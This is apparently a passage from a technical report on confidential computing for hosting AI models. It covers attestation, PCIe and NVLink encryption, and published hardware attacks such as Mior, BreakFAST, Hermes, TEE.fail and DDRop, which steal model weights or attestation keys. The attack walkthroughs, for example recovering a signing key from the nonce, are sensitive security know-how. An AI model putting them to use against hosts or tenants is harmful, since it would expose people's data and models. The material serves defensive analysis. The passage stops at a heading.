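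A provider that advertises a processor with TDX Connect may mean only that the chip supports it. The tenant should ask whether its GPU enters the RUN state, and whether the tenant's own software can read the card's certificates and measurements before that happens.

New admission code can also contain flaws. In December 2025, Intel published a low-severity advisory for TDX Connect about possible information disclosure or privilege escalation. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software in November 2026. They were part of a batch of more than 200 Intel and AMD vulnerabilities, and some fixes for the batch were still pending.

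### Mior, which uses a device as false memory

Device checks assume that the processor has set up its own protections correctly. Researchers at ETH Zurich have broken that assumption on AMD's processors several times with attacks they call XCA, which corrupt the routes between the processor's parts. One of these attacks, *Mior* (2026), published at the CCS security conference, uses an attached device to corrupt the routes.

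In the group's earlier Fabricked attack, the host dropped some of the PSP's writes before they reached the page-ownership table, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table (RMP). In Mior, the host redirects the PSP's reads and writes to the memory of a graphics card it controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe the PSP reads its values back to check them. The card can return those values, so the check succeeds and SEV-SNP starts without an error.

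Part of the real table stays uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor can rewrite the other protections. *RMPocalypse*, a 2025 attack, had already shown that a single 8-byte overwrite is enough to compromise the whole table.

The researchers used Mior to turn on debugging for a confidential VM configured to forbid it, and then read and changed the VM's memory with the PSP's own debug commands. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the wrong software. Both tests also succeeded when they turned on ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory.

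Neither the IOMMU nor TDISP would have stopped this. The IOMMU checks requests that devices send to memory, but here the processor sends requests to a device. TDISP would not help because the graphics card never requests admission to a VM, and the damage happens before the tenant's VM starts. SEV-TIO is also exposed because the PSP, which Mior deceives, manages device admission.

XCA describes Mior as software-only because the attack doesn't require physical access to the server. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS and have a suitable PCIe device. AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and BIOS as hostile, and an AI server is likely to contain a suitable card.

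The researchers tested only one processor, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no such machines on which they could change the BIOS. AMD lists a fix in its SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December, with fixes for embedded chips later. Many servers may therefore lack the full fix for some time after the attack became public in November. The patch for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw.

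XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) involves rogue peripherals even more directly, because it switches off the IOMMU protection for confidential VMs, after which any device capable of DMA can read their memory. The hypervisor redirects the PSP's ordinary memory accesses to two on-chip components that together give access to the processor's control settings. The PSP then uses its own privileges to change those settings to values the hypervisor chose.

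BreakFAST worked on an EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). The researchers reported it to AMD in September 2025 and published in May 2026. In its bulletin, AMD attributes one of the two underlying flaws to a missing lock on routing registers and rates that flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10.

XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reaches a similar result by making the PSP and the main processor cores read different contents from the same memory. All these attacks target AMD. *BreakFAST* leaves open whether Intel's and Arm's internal connections have comparable flaws, since nobody has fully studied them in this context.

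### Trusting the accelerator's maker

Even if those flaws were fixed, the tenant would still have to trust the accelerator's maker. NVIDIA certifies each GPU's key, signs its firmware and wrote the code that measures that firmware, so these checks would not expose a dishonest maker.

Researchers generally accept this risk. ACAI's designers, like ccAI's, trust the hardware makers, including those of the processor cores and PCIe ports. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker than most researchers do, one who can plug in malicious machines and probe the connections between them. They believe PCIe encryption and device certification can't be trusted against such an attacker. Yet they trust the makers of TEE hardware and exclude hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip.

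The main reason to trust the chip's maker is that a tenant cannot inspect the circuits of a finished GPU, and somebody has to make the chip that handles the plaintext. Signed firmware also greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, because installing hostile code then takes the maker's signing key or a flaw in the signature check, rather than just control of the host. A hostile maker would also need a way to get the weights out of the provider's data centre, perhaps with help from the provider or through another compromised device.

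These reasons make an attack by the maker less likely, but they aren't much evidence that the firmware is safe. Most of GPU-CC's firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA's patents too broad and legalistic to interpret easily. The tenant can use a signature to check who approved the firmware, but to find out what the firmware does, they would need the source code and a way to match it to the version on the card.

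Honest makers also release faulty firmware. AMD's February 2026 bulletin lists flaws found in internal and outside audits, including one in an on-chip debugging interface rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. If a comparable flaw let an attacker run code inside a GPU's security processor, the attacker might not need the maker's cooperation.

A stolen firmware-signing key could be worse than a single firmware bug, because its holder could sign malicious firmware that every card trusting that key would accept. Stealing one card's identity key does less damage, because the thief can impersonate only that card and the maker can revoke its certificate. Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors shows that secrets inside a chip can be extracted, although they obtained the secret behind attestation, not AMD's firmware-signing key.

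The supply chain adds potential attackers whom the tenant may not have considered. NVIDIA loads identity keys during manufacture, so someone who copied a key at that point could later build an emulator that passed authentication. An attacker could also get physical access to a card or processor on its way to the data centre. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that might let someone with physical access run code on the security coprocessor. AMD released mitigations in December 2025 but placed the attack outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

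ITX, the Graphcore design, already accounts for a hostile factory. Other makers could reduce the same risk by having each chip generate its own private key, so that the factory handles only the public key. A hidden circuit could still read the private key later.

Outside audits would give tenants better evidence about the firmware. Google's security teams reviewed AMD's coprocessor, and their report, *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022), included a way to recover a VM's launch secrets and an attack that weakened the RMP. The later attacks on the RMP show that one audit can't find everything. Audits work best when the maker repeats them for new versions and publishes enough for others to confirm that the card runs the audited code.

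If tenants accepted only firmware listed in a public log of every signed release, a manufacturer or someone who stole its signing key couldn't give one customer's card a special version without leaving a record. This protection relies on the card measuring its firmware accurately, so the fixed code that takes the first measurement would need especially careful review.

The company can already reduce its exposure by accepting only specific firmware versions rather than any that NVIDIA has signed. The company's policy would then reject a newly signed hostile release until somebody reviewed and approved it. The company would have to update the list quickly when NVIDIA fixed a flaw, or the policy would keep it on the vulnerable version.

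## Probing the links that carry data to and between accelerators

The chips in the company's server exchange data over connectors, cables and copper traces that someone inside the data centre can reach. Even if every chip is genuine and runs trustworthy firmware, a technician could tap these links without logging in or changing any software.

### What a tap on PCIe shows

A PCIe analyser sits between the processor and a card, copies the signals as they pass, and decodes them into packets. Each packet has a header, and many also carry data, called the payload. Wang and colleagues list the main header fields as the packet type, the data length, the address, and identifiers for the requesting and completing devices. A write needs one packet, while a read needs a request and a reply, which share a number called a tag so that the requester can match them.

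An observer on an unencrypted link can read the weights and prompts in the payloads. The headers show where each piece goes in the GPU's memory, which helps the observer reassemble the data.

An analyser only listens, so it threatens confidentiality. An attacker whose interposer can hold packets back and send its own also threatens integrity, in several ways:

- **Altering** a packet can change a weight or make the GPU run a different program.
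- **Replaying** an old packet can restore weights that the company has since corrected.
- **Reordering** packets can start a calculation before its new data arrives, so that the GPU uses old values.
- **Deleting** a packet can leave an update incomplete.
- **Rerouting** a packet, by changing the address or identifier in its header, can send data to the wrong memory or the wrong device.

PCIe's error checks are designed to catch errors caused by electrical noise. They use no secret key, so an attacker who changes a packet can recalculate the check. A hostile host can also attempt most of these attacks without a probe, by targeting the staging buffers in server memory.

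### How Hermes rebuilt a neural network from PCIe traffic

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) showed how much an attacker can learn just by listening to an unencrypted link. The attacker is a customer who has bought a machine containing somebody else's AI model and wants to stop paying the licence fee. The processor and the GPU are well protected, but the PCIe link between them is not.

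A recording of the link is hard to interpret. NVIDIA does not document its command formats, packets arrive out of order, and only 1 to 2 percent of them are useful for rebuilding the model. The traffic also does not include the type of each layer in the model, because the processor determines layer types before sending anything.

Zhu and colleagues first ran models they already knew on each type of GPU and built a database that matched each GPU program to the type of layer it computes. They then recorded the victim model's traffic while it classified a single image. After sorting the packets, they looked up the programs in the database, read each layer's settings from the commands that launched it, and collected the weights from the data transfers.

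The tests covered three image-recognition models on three consumer GPUs, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. Each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, original and rebuilt | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5–11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11–17 minutes |
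| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6–10 minutes |

The company's model is more than 4,000 times as large as the largest of these. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, which was slightly too little even for a 500 MB version of VGG16, because the traffic includes a lot of data besides the weights. Zhu and colleagues point to analysers with 64 GB of storage and suggest recording a larger model in overlapping pieces, though they didn't test this. An attacker who worked with the host could restart the company's VM to make it load the weights again. A model's size therefore slows the attack, but a tenant shouldn't count on it as a defence.

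Zhu and colleagues named encryption as the first possible defence, but noted that ordinary GPUs of the time had no hardware for it. NVIDIA added that hardware in the H100.

### Detecting altered, replayed and dropped messages

GPU-CC protects PCIe traffic with AES-GCM, which encrypts each message and produces an authentication tag for it. Besides the key, AES-GCM needs an initialisation vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must be different for each message. GPU-CC uses a counter as the IV. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver ignores any IV sent with the message and uses its own count.

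Suppose the company's VM sends four blocks of weights, A, B, C and D, and encrypts them with counts 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows what happens when an attacker makes three separate attempts to interfere.

| Attack | Block that arrives | Sender's count | GPU's count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one bit of B | Altered B | 2 | 2 | The tag doesn't match the data, so the GPU rejects it |
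| Send A again after B | A | 1 | 3 | The counts differ, so the tag check fails |
| Drop C | D | 4 | 3 | The counts differ, so the tag check fails |

The authentication tag matters most when an attacker alters encrypted traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur consider it highly improbable that such a change would have a predictable result. But AES-GCM encrypts by combining the data with a stream of pseudorandom bits, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. Without the tag, an attacker who knew where a weight was could reverse its sign without being able to read it.

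A counter also catches reordering, because if D arrives before C, the GPU will check D with count 3 and the check will fail. A dropped message is harder to catch. The GPU can detect that C is missing only when D arrives, so if the attacker drops D, the last block, the GPU can't distinguish the loss from the normal end of the transfer. The company's software therefore has to wait for confirmation that all four blocks arrived.

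An attacker can still stop the work by causing repeated failed checks. The counter only prevents the GPU from computing on altered or outdated data.

### Why a key must be replaced before its counter runs out

If the counter returned to 1 while the key stayed the same, a recording of the original block A would pass the check again. The encryption would also fail, because the same key and count produce the same stream of pseudorandom bits.

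A four-bit example shows why. Suppose the stream is 0110. Combining it with the plaintext 1010, by writing 1 wherever the two differ and 0 elsewhere, gives the ciphertext 1100. The same stream turns a second plaintext, 0011, into 0101. Combining the two ciphertexts gives 1001, the same result as combining the two plaintexts, because the stream cancels out. An attacker who knows one message can therefore work out the other. This is a realistic danger for AI models, since many private models are adapted from open ones whose weights anyone can download. Repeating a count also weakens the tags and can let an attacker forge messages.

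How long a counter lasts depends on how much of the IV a design uses for counting. A full 96-bit counter would last trillions of years at a billion messages a second, while a 32-bit counter would run out in about 72 minutes at only a million messages a second. Cryptographers also advise against encrypting too much data with one key, whatever the counter's length. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically and lets users change the policy.

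Several channels can share a key if they never use the same IV. Gu and colleagues found that channels on the same GPU copy engine share keys but keep their own counters, so NVIDIA has to make sure the counters' ranges never overlap.

### Encrypting in software or on the link

With GPU-CC's staging buffers, software encrypts the data before it reaches the link, so neither the host nor someone with a probe can read it on the way to the GPU. The PCIe hardware in between needs no special features.

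However, the driver's developers have to decide what to encrypt. Gu and colleagues warn that this complicates the software and increases the risk of leaving something unprotected. PCIe headers also stay readable, because the link needs them to deliver the packets.

Software encryption is also slow. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured transfers to an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell GPU, at 55.5 GB/s in normal mode and 11.3 GB/s in confidential mode. The company could therefore load 70 GB onto one card in 1.3 seconds without protection and in about 6 seconds with it. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core encrypts data for each GPU at a time. Using 16 threads instead of one cut the transfer speed to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s.

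Better software can recover much of the loss. Yin and Wang opened several sessions with the GPU and transferred data through them at once. This cut the loading time of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 287 seconds to 8.4.

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves encryption and integrity checks into the PCIe hardware at each end of the link. It protects all traffic on the link, including small register writes that a driver's developers might overlook, and authenticates both headers and payloads. It normally leaves headers readable so that switches can route packets.

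IDE's protection ends at the processor, where the hardware decrypts the traffic. IDE alone therefore defends against a probe but not against a hostile hypervisor. Keeping the host from accessing the decrypted data also requires the TDISP admission procedure.

Both ends of the link must support IDE, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Wang and colleagues point out that this excludes older accelerators, and they consider encrypting the full link inflexible. Their ccAI controller instead sets the level of protection for each packet.

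### The IDE flaws disclosed in December 2025

IDE uses AES-GCM too, but it can't use one strict counter for all packets. PCIe lets some kinds of packets overtake others to prevent blockages, so IDE counts different kinds separately and needs extra rules about which kinds may overtake others. Packets can also arrive after the receiver has timed out. According to The Hacker News (2025), four Intel employees found three flaws in how the specification handles such cases.

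The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes them:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | A receiving port lacks an integrity check on the order of packets | The receiver uses outdated data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | The receiver doesn't fully clear a request that has timed out | It accepts a wrong reply that has a matching tag |
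| CVE-2025-9614 | The system doesn't fully clear or re-key an encrypted stream | The receiver uses old packets left over from before |

The second flaw could affect secrecy as well as integrity. The CERT Coordination Center explains that if a new request reuses the tag of one that timed out, a reply may go to the wrong security context, possibly a different tenant's VM.

None of the flaws lets an attacker break the encryption or work out a key. To exploit them, an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe link and has to create specific patterns of traffic. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the severity of CVE-2025-9612 at 1.8 out of 10, partly because the attack is complex and requires high privileges. That rating makes sense for an ordinary server, where someone with such access could do far worse things. It is less reassuring for confidential computing, because IDE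 is designed to stop attackers who have this access.

Intel and AMD confirmed that all three flaws affect their products. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* names some Xeon 6 chips and the EPYC 9005 series, which are among the two companies' newest server processors. The CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA as not affected but gives no reason. When it published its note on the flaws, it had no answer from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

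PCI-SIG, the organisation that maintains the PCIe standard, issued a correction to version 6.0 and a draft change that improves detection of reordered packets. Manufacturers can also apply the change to devices built to version 5. Tenants depend on providers to install the resulting firmware, and the CERT Coordination Center warns that operating systems and applications may not detect an attack.

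These flaws matter for systems that rely on IDE. They don't affect the traffic of a GPU that still uses staging buffers, because software encrypts and numbers the messages before they reach PCIe.

### NVLink traffic between the company's GPUs

Most of the traffic between the company's two GPUs crosses NVLink and, in NVIDIA's larger servers, switch chips called NVSwitches.

The amount of traffic follows from the model's design. Llama-2-70B, an open model of the same size, has 80 layers and represents each token within a layer as 8,192 numbers. If two GPUs split every layer between them, they usually exchange partial results twice per layer. At 2 bytes per number, each exchange is about 16 KB, and the 160 exchanges total roughly 2.6 MB in each direction per token.

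The weights normally stay where they are during this work, so a tap on NVLink would not copy the model the way Hermes did. But someone who recorded the partial results and had the weights, or those of a similar open model, might be able to reconstruct the prompt.

NVIDIA originally treated NVLink as untrusted. According to its documentation, GPUs in confidential mode had to encrypt all NVLink data by passing it through their copy engines, which added delay. Protected PCIe, the H100's multi-GPU mode, avoids this delay by trusting NVLink and sending data over it unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* calls this an explicit trade-off between performance and security.

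According to the same reply, NVLink analysers are scarce, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the probe might disturb the signal enough for the tenant to notice errors or a slowdown. These obstacles would stop a casual thief, but a state-backed attacker might be able to build or buy the equipment.

### What Blackwell and later systems encrypt

Blackwell GPUs have hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic, but software support took time. The August release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential mode on the B200 only for single GPUs. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that NVLink doesn't appear in an eight-GPU confidential VM, then later confirms that it works with encryption under driver release 590.

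By mid-2026, outside groups had run AI models this way. Asad and Grunseid used eight B200s with NVLink encryption and found that the slowdown grew with the share of time the GPUs spent exchanging data. Throughput fell by about 1.5 percent for a model on four GPUs and about 3 percent for the same model on eight. Confidential mode also blocks multicast, in which a switch sends one GPU's message to several others at once, so some programs must use a slower method.

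Encryption would produce an overhead that rises with NVLink traffic, so this is good evidence that the feature is in use. It is not evidence that the feature is secure, because only a recording from the link could confirm that every message crosses it as ciphertext.

| System | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted in software | Plaintext on NVLink |
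| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Encrypted in software; IDE possible with suitable processors and drivers | Encrypted in NVLink hardware, for up to eight GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted across 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA |

NVIDIA calls Blackwell the first GPU able to join a VM's trusted environment directly over PCIe, but Asad and Grunseid, and separately Yin and Wang, measured Blackwell systems that still used staging buffers. Yin and Wang leave TDISP for future work.

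The company can also now take two GPUs instead of all eight in a server. Yin and Wang ran confidential VMs with two B300s each, and separate tenants used different GPUs in the same server at the same time. The GPUs within a VM exchanged data at 510 GB/s. Sharing a server adds a new concern, because the host runs the Fabric Manager, which sets the switches' routes. Yin and Wang found that a tenant's attestation evidence covers neither this software nor the routes. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, by contrast, the tenant receives the switches along with the GPUs, and NVIDIA includes their configuration in attestation.

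If the host misroutes a message on Blackwell, encryption should make it useless to a GPU without the right key. The host could still interrupt the traffic or route it through a point where it is easier to record.

NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72 is in full production, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This encryption would cover models far too large for eight GPUs. However, the measurements by Asad and Grunseid and by Yin and Wang don't include any systems newer than Blackwell, so for now tenants have only NVIDIA's description.

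A model spread over several servers also sends data across the data centre's network. Neither NVLink encryption nor IDE covers that traffic, so the tenant needs another layer of encryption. Asad and Grunseid expect such transfers to be harder to run efficiently in confidential mode, but didn't measure them.

### What an observer learns from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a message contains but not when it crosses the link, how long it is or which way it goes. An AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as its plaintext, plus a short tag. Someone who watches the company load its model sees about 70 GB go to each of two cards and can guess that the model has around 70 billion parameters.

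The GPUs process all the tokens in a prompt before they start generating the answer. At 2.6 MB per token, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a burst of about 2.6 GB in each direction on NVLink. The GPUs then exchange a small, regular amount of data for each token of the answer, and a small transfer over PCIe returns the token to the VM. An observer could estimate the length of the prompt, count the tokens in the answer and measure how fast the model generates them.

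The traffic may also give clues to the model's structure. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model with 36 layers. It sends the GPU five calculations per layer and one more at the end, or 181 per step. An observer who could pick out these submissions on the link could count them and guess the number of layers. Asad and Grunseid recommend CUDA graphs, which submit a whole step at once, because the graphs nearly eliminate the slowdown in this test. The graphs would probably also hide much of the pattern.

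None of these studies demonstrates such an attack on GPU-CC's encrypted links. Before Hermes, researchers had used patterns of activity on memory and PCIe buses to predict part of a neural network's structure, which Zhu and colleagues count as a partial recovery. Gu and colleagues expect encryption to make this kind of analysis harder, but they don't claim that encryption rules it out. NVIDIA restricts precise timers on the GPU in confidential mode to prevent timing leaks, but someone with a probe can use their own clock.

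The company could hide more by padding every message to a fixed size and sending dummy data when the model is idle, but this would take up bandwidth that the model could otherwise use. Serving many users together adds much less overhead and, as with the timing attacks on shared GPUs, makes it hard to match a message's length to one person's prompt. This protection is lost when only one user is active, as may happen at night.

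## Probing the memory bus

Everything the company's confidential VM sends to its GPUs first sits in the server's main memory, along with the driver's copies of the GPU session keys. All of this is in the VM's private memory, which the processor encrypts. An attacker who got past that encryption could read the data and keys without tapping PCIe or opening a GPU.

Main memory is also unusually easy to reach. It comes on removable modules, or DIMMs, that plug into slots on the motherboard so that technicians can add or replace them. An interposer placed between a module and its slot can access the memory bus, the wires that join the processor to its memory. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip, so the interposer captures ciphertext. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly defeated this protection without breaking the cipher, by exploiting two weaknesses in how servers use it.

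### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

The first weakness is deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. According to Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, this is how AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX, the server version of Intel's SGX and Arm's CCA all encrypt memory. The processor calculates a mask *m* from the address and then encrypts the value *v* like this:

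*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*

Here *c* is the ciphertext and *P* is encryption with the secret key. The symbol ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The mask makes the same value encrypt differently at different addresses, but writing that value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext.

A toy version with 4-bit values shows the effect. Suppose the mask is 0110 for address 500 and 1001 for address 501.

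| Write | Address | Value | Value ⊕ mask | After encryption by *P* | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1010 | 1100 | 0001 | 0111 |
| 2 | 500 | 0011 | 0101 | 1111 | 1001 |
| 3 | 500 | 1010 | 1100 | 0001 | 0111 |
| 4 | 501 | 1010 | 0011 | 1000 | 0001 |

An observer on the bus sees only the addresses and the last column. Writes 1 and 3 match, so the observer knows the VM stored the same value both times. If the observer knows what the program stored in write 1, perhaps because it always starts with the same constant, they can read 0111 at address 500 as 1010 from then on. By continuing to watch, the observer can build a dictionary of such matches.

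Real processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks. Intel (2026) notes that each 64-byte line of memory contains four blocks, each with its own dictionary. Nobody could list all 2<sup>128</sup> possible values of a block, so the method works only where a program chooses among a few likely ones.

Model weights are therefore a poor target, because eight 2-byte weights fill a block, an outsider can rarely guess all eight, and the VM normally writes them only once. Cryptographic keys are a better target, because programs that use them often handle a few predictable values in an order that depends on the key.

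### Old data still decrypts

The second weakness is that server memory lacks freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest data written. In the toy example, address 500 holds the ciphertext 0111 after write 1, and write 2 should replace it with 1001. If an attacker stops write 2 from reaching the memory, 0111 stays there, and the VM's next read decrypts it to 1010. The processor cannot tell that this valid value is out of date.

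GPU-CC would detect the same replay attack on PCIe, where both sides count messages. The memory encryption doesn't count writes, so the company's data is less protected against replay in the VM's private memory than on its way to the GPU.

An attacker can exploit deterministic encryption just by listening, but exploiting the lack of freshness means interfering with what the memory stores.

### Stealing a working model from repeated ciphertext

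In 2024, Yuan and colleagues exploited the deterministic encryption in AMD's SEV to steal AI models. They didn't need a probe, because a hypervisor could read the ciphertext of a VM's memory.

A neural network running on a processor repeatedly writes intermediate results to the same addresses. These results depend on the weights, so the weights also affect which writes repeat the previous ciphertext. Yuan and colleagues recorded the pattern of these repeats and gave it to a second neural network, which they had trained to produce weights for a substitute model. The substitute does the same job as the original with different weights.

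The attacker needs to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task, and doesn't have to query the model or know its structure. If the model gives yes-or-no answers, one recorded run is enough. If it sorts inputs into *k* categories, the attack treats the task as *k* yes-or-no questions and needs at least *k* recorded runs. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, with test accuracies of 77 to 97 percent. An attacker could also use the substitute to help tell whether a particular record was in the training data, or to work out which bits to flip to ruin the original model.

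The attack doesn't directly apply to the company's chatbot, because the stolen models did classification and regression (predicting a number) and ran on the server's processor. With GPU-CC, the intermediate results stay in the GPU's own memory, where neither the hypervisor nor a probe on the memory bus could read them. A tenant is more exposed to this attack if they run a small model on the processor alone to avoid the risks of accelerators.

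AMD's ciphertext hiding now stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext. But Yuan and colleagues had already pointed out that someone snooping on the memory bus could collect ciphertext from any TEE that uses deterministic encryption.

### WireTap and Battering RAM on DDR4 memory

Two research groups published such bus attacks in autumn 2025. Both targeted servers with DDR4, the generation of memory before today's DDR5.

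WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads traffic on the memory bus but cannot change what is in memory. The researchers used second-hand electronics and slowed the bus so that they could record its traffic. SC Media reports that they took control of an SGX enclave and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000. With the key, an attacker can sign evidence that a program is running inside SGX when it is running without that protection. According to SecurityWeek, the machine was in "fully trusted status", so the provider could not have prevented the theft by installing updates. The attack targeted SGX, not a confidential VM.

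Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the signals on the memory bus. It builds on *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), an attack that cost about $10 and needed one-time access to a memory module. BadRAM created aliases, which are two addresses that lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can use one address to reach data that the processor protects only under the other. Intel and AMD responded by checking for aliases when the server starts.

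Battering RAM gets past this check because its interposer behaves normally at first. The attacker later flips a switch, and the interposer begins to redirect protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). The device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

Keysight reports that the attack could read and write the protected memory of Intel's SGX in plaintext, while on AMD's SEV-SNP it falsified attestation. The designs' use of keys may explain part of the difference. SGX uses one key for all protected memory on a processor, so an attacker's enclave can decrypt ciphertext captured from someone else's, whereas SEV-SNP gives each VM its own key.

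Battering RAM doesn't work on DDR5, which sends addresses in a different format. Intel (2025) says that cryptographic integrity, an optional setting on its newer processors, can provide additional protection against aliases.

### TEE.fail reaches DDR5

In October 2025, members of the WireTap team extended their attack to DDR5, and therefore to current confidential VMs, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.). They built a setup for tapping server memory for less than $1,000, using outdated signal recorders bought second-hand and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

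The attacker must install the interposer and control the server's operating system. The interposer can watch only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least 16 for TDX and SGX on these servers, so the attacker uses the operating system to place the target data on the channel being watched. The attack takes about three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

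Chuang and colleagues used a dictionary to steal attestation keys from Intel processors. To sign each report, the processor multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by a new secret number, *k*. To save work, it first calculates a table of multiples of the point, then uses a few bits of *k* at a time to pick entries from it.

If the groups were two bits long, for example, the table would have four entries, numbered 0 to 3. For *k* = 10001110, the processor would use entries 2, 0, 3 and 2. Anyone can calculate the entries, but the order in which the processor uses them is secret. Chuang and colleagues collected each entry's ciphertext, watched which ones appeared during signing, and recovered *k* from the order.

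The signature itself then gives away the permanent key. A signature in this scheme consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k* (mod *n*)

Here *z* is a fingerprint of the signed message, *d* is the permanent private key and *n* is a fixed public number. Someone who has the message, the signature and *k* has only one unknown left:

*d* = (*sk* − *z*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Recording a single signature was enough to recover the key. WireTap had proposed, as one countermeasure, encrypting the signature inside the attestation document. Under the formula, an attacker who knew *k* but not *r* and *s* could not compute the key.

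Chuang and colleagues stole the key from a fully updated machine and could use it to sign reports for both SGX and TDX. They could also present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 line as affected.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers probing the memory bus extracted a signing key from inside a confidential VM despite AMD's ciphertext hiding. The VM was running OpenSSL's constant-time signing code, which is designed so that its running time doesn't depend on the key. This protects against timing attacks, but the memory encryption still produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address.

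TEE.fail can't alter memory. It extracted keys from predictable calculations but did not extract model weights, and it did not break the encryption between the VM and the GPU. But a tenant can't rely on these limits, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key may not need to read the VM's memory.

### DDRop makes writes disappear

DDRop, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published in September 2026, is the first attack to interfere actively with DDR5 in this way. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) calculate that the parts for one device cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten, not counting development or assembly. The team also published its designs, so later attackers don't have to repeat the development work.

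Earlier DDR5 interposers used bulky equipment and slowed the memory bus, which an observant operator might notice. DDRop runs at full speed. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS needs one brief visit to install it, then carries out the rest of the attack in software.

DDRop exploits DDR5's error handling. It makes a write command look faulty, so the memory module discards the command. It then stops the module's error report from reaching the processor. The old data stays in place, and the processor behaves as if the write had succeeded.

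De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to take over a page table on Intel's TDX. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only its own trusted module change them. The module first fills each new table with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps older ciphertext, prepared by the attacker, that decrypts to entries the attacker chose. The attacker's own confidential VM can then reach any physical address in the server, and this step worked every time.

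The attacker's next options depend on which of two integrity modes the provider has chosen for TDX. The default, logical integrity, records whether each line of memory belongs to a confidential VM but cannot detect every change to the data. Cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit authentication code to each line. The processor calculates this code with a secret key and checks it whenever it reads the line.

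| What the attacker can do | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt another tenant's VM | Yes | No |
| Turn on debug mode in that VM and copy its memory | Yes | No |
| Give the attacker's own VM a false launch measurement | Yes | Yes |

The attacker turns on debug mode by overwriting the victim VM's encrypted settings. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, as with Fabricked on AMD's processors. The hypervisor can then copy the VM's memory in plaintext and restore the original ciphertext. The VM keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change. For the company, this would expose prompts, GPU session keys and any weights still in server memory.

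Cryptographic integrity blocks this because data written with the attacker's key has the wrong authentication code for the victim's VM. It doesn't help when attackers change their own VM, where the code is correct. The attacker can start a VM containing a back door and give it the launch measurement of the company's genuine one. If the company's key server accepted that measurement, it would send the attacker the key to the weights. Cryptographic integrity is still worth having because it protects running VMs, but it doesn't protect the weights from DDRop.

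DDRop also interferes with VMs under AMD's SEV-SNP. The forged attestation reports, however, are a result for TDX only.

### Why servers don't use stronger encryption

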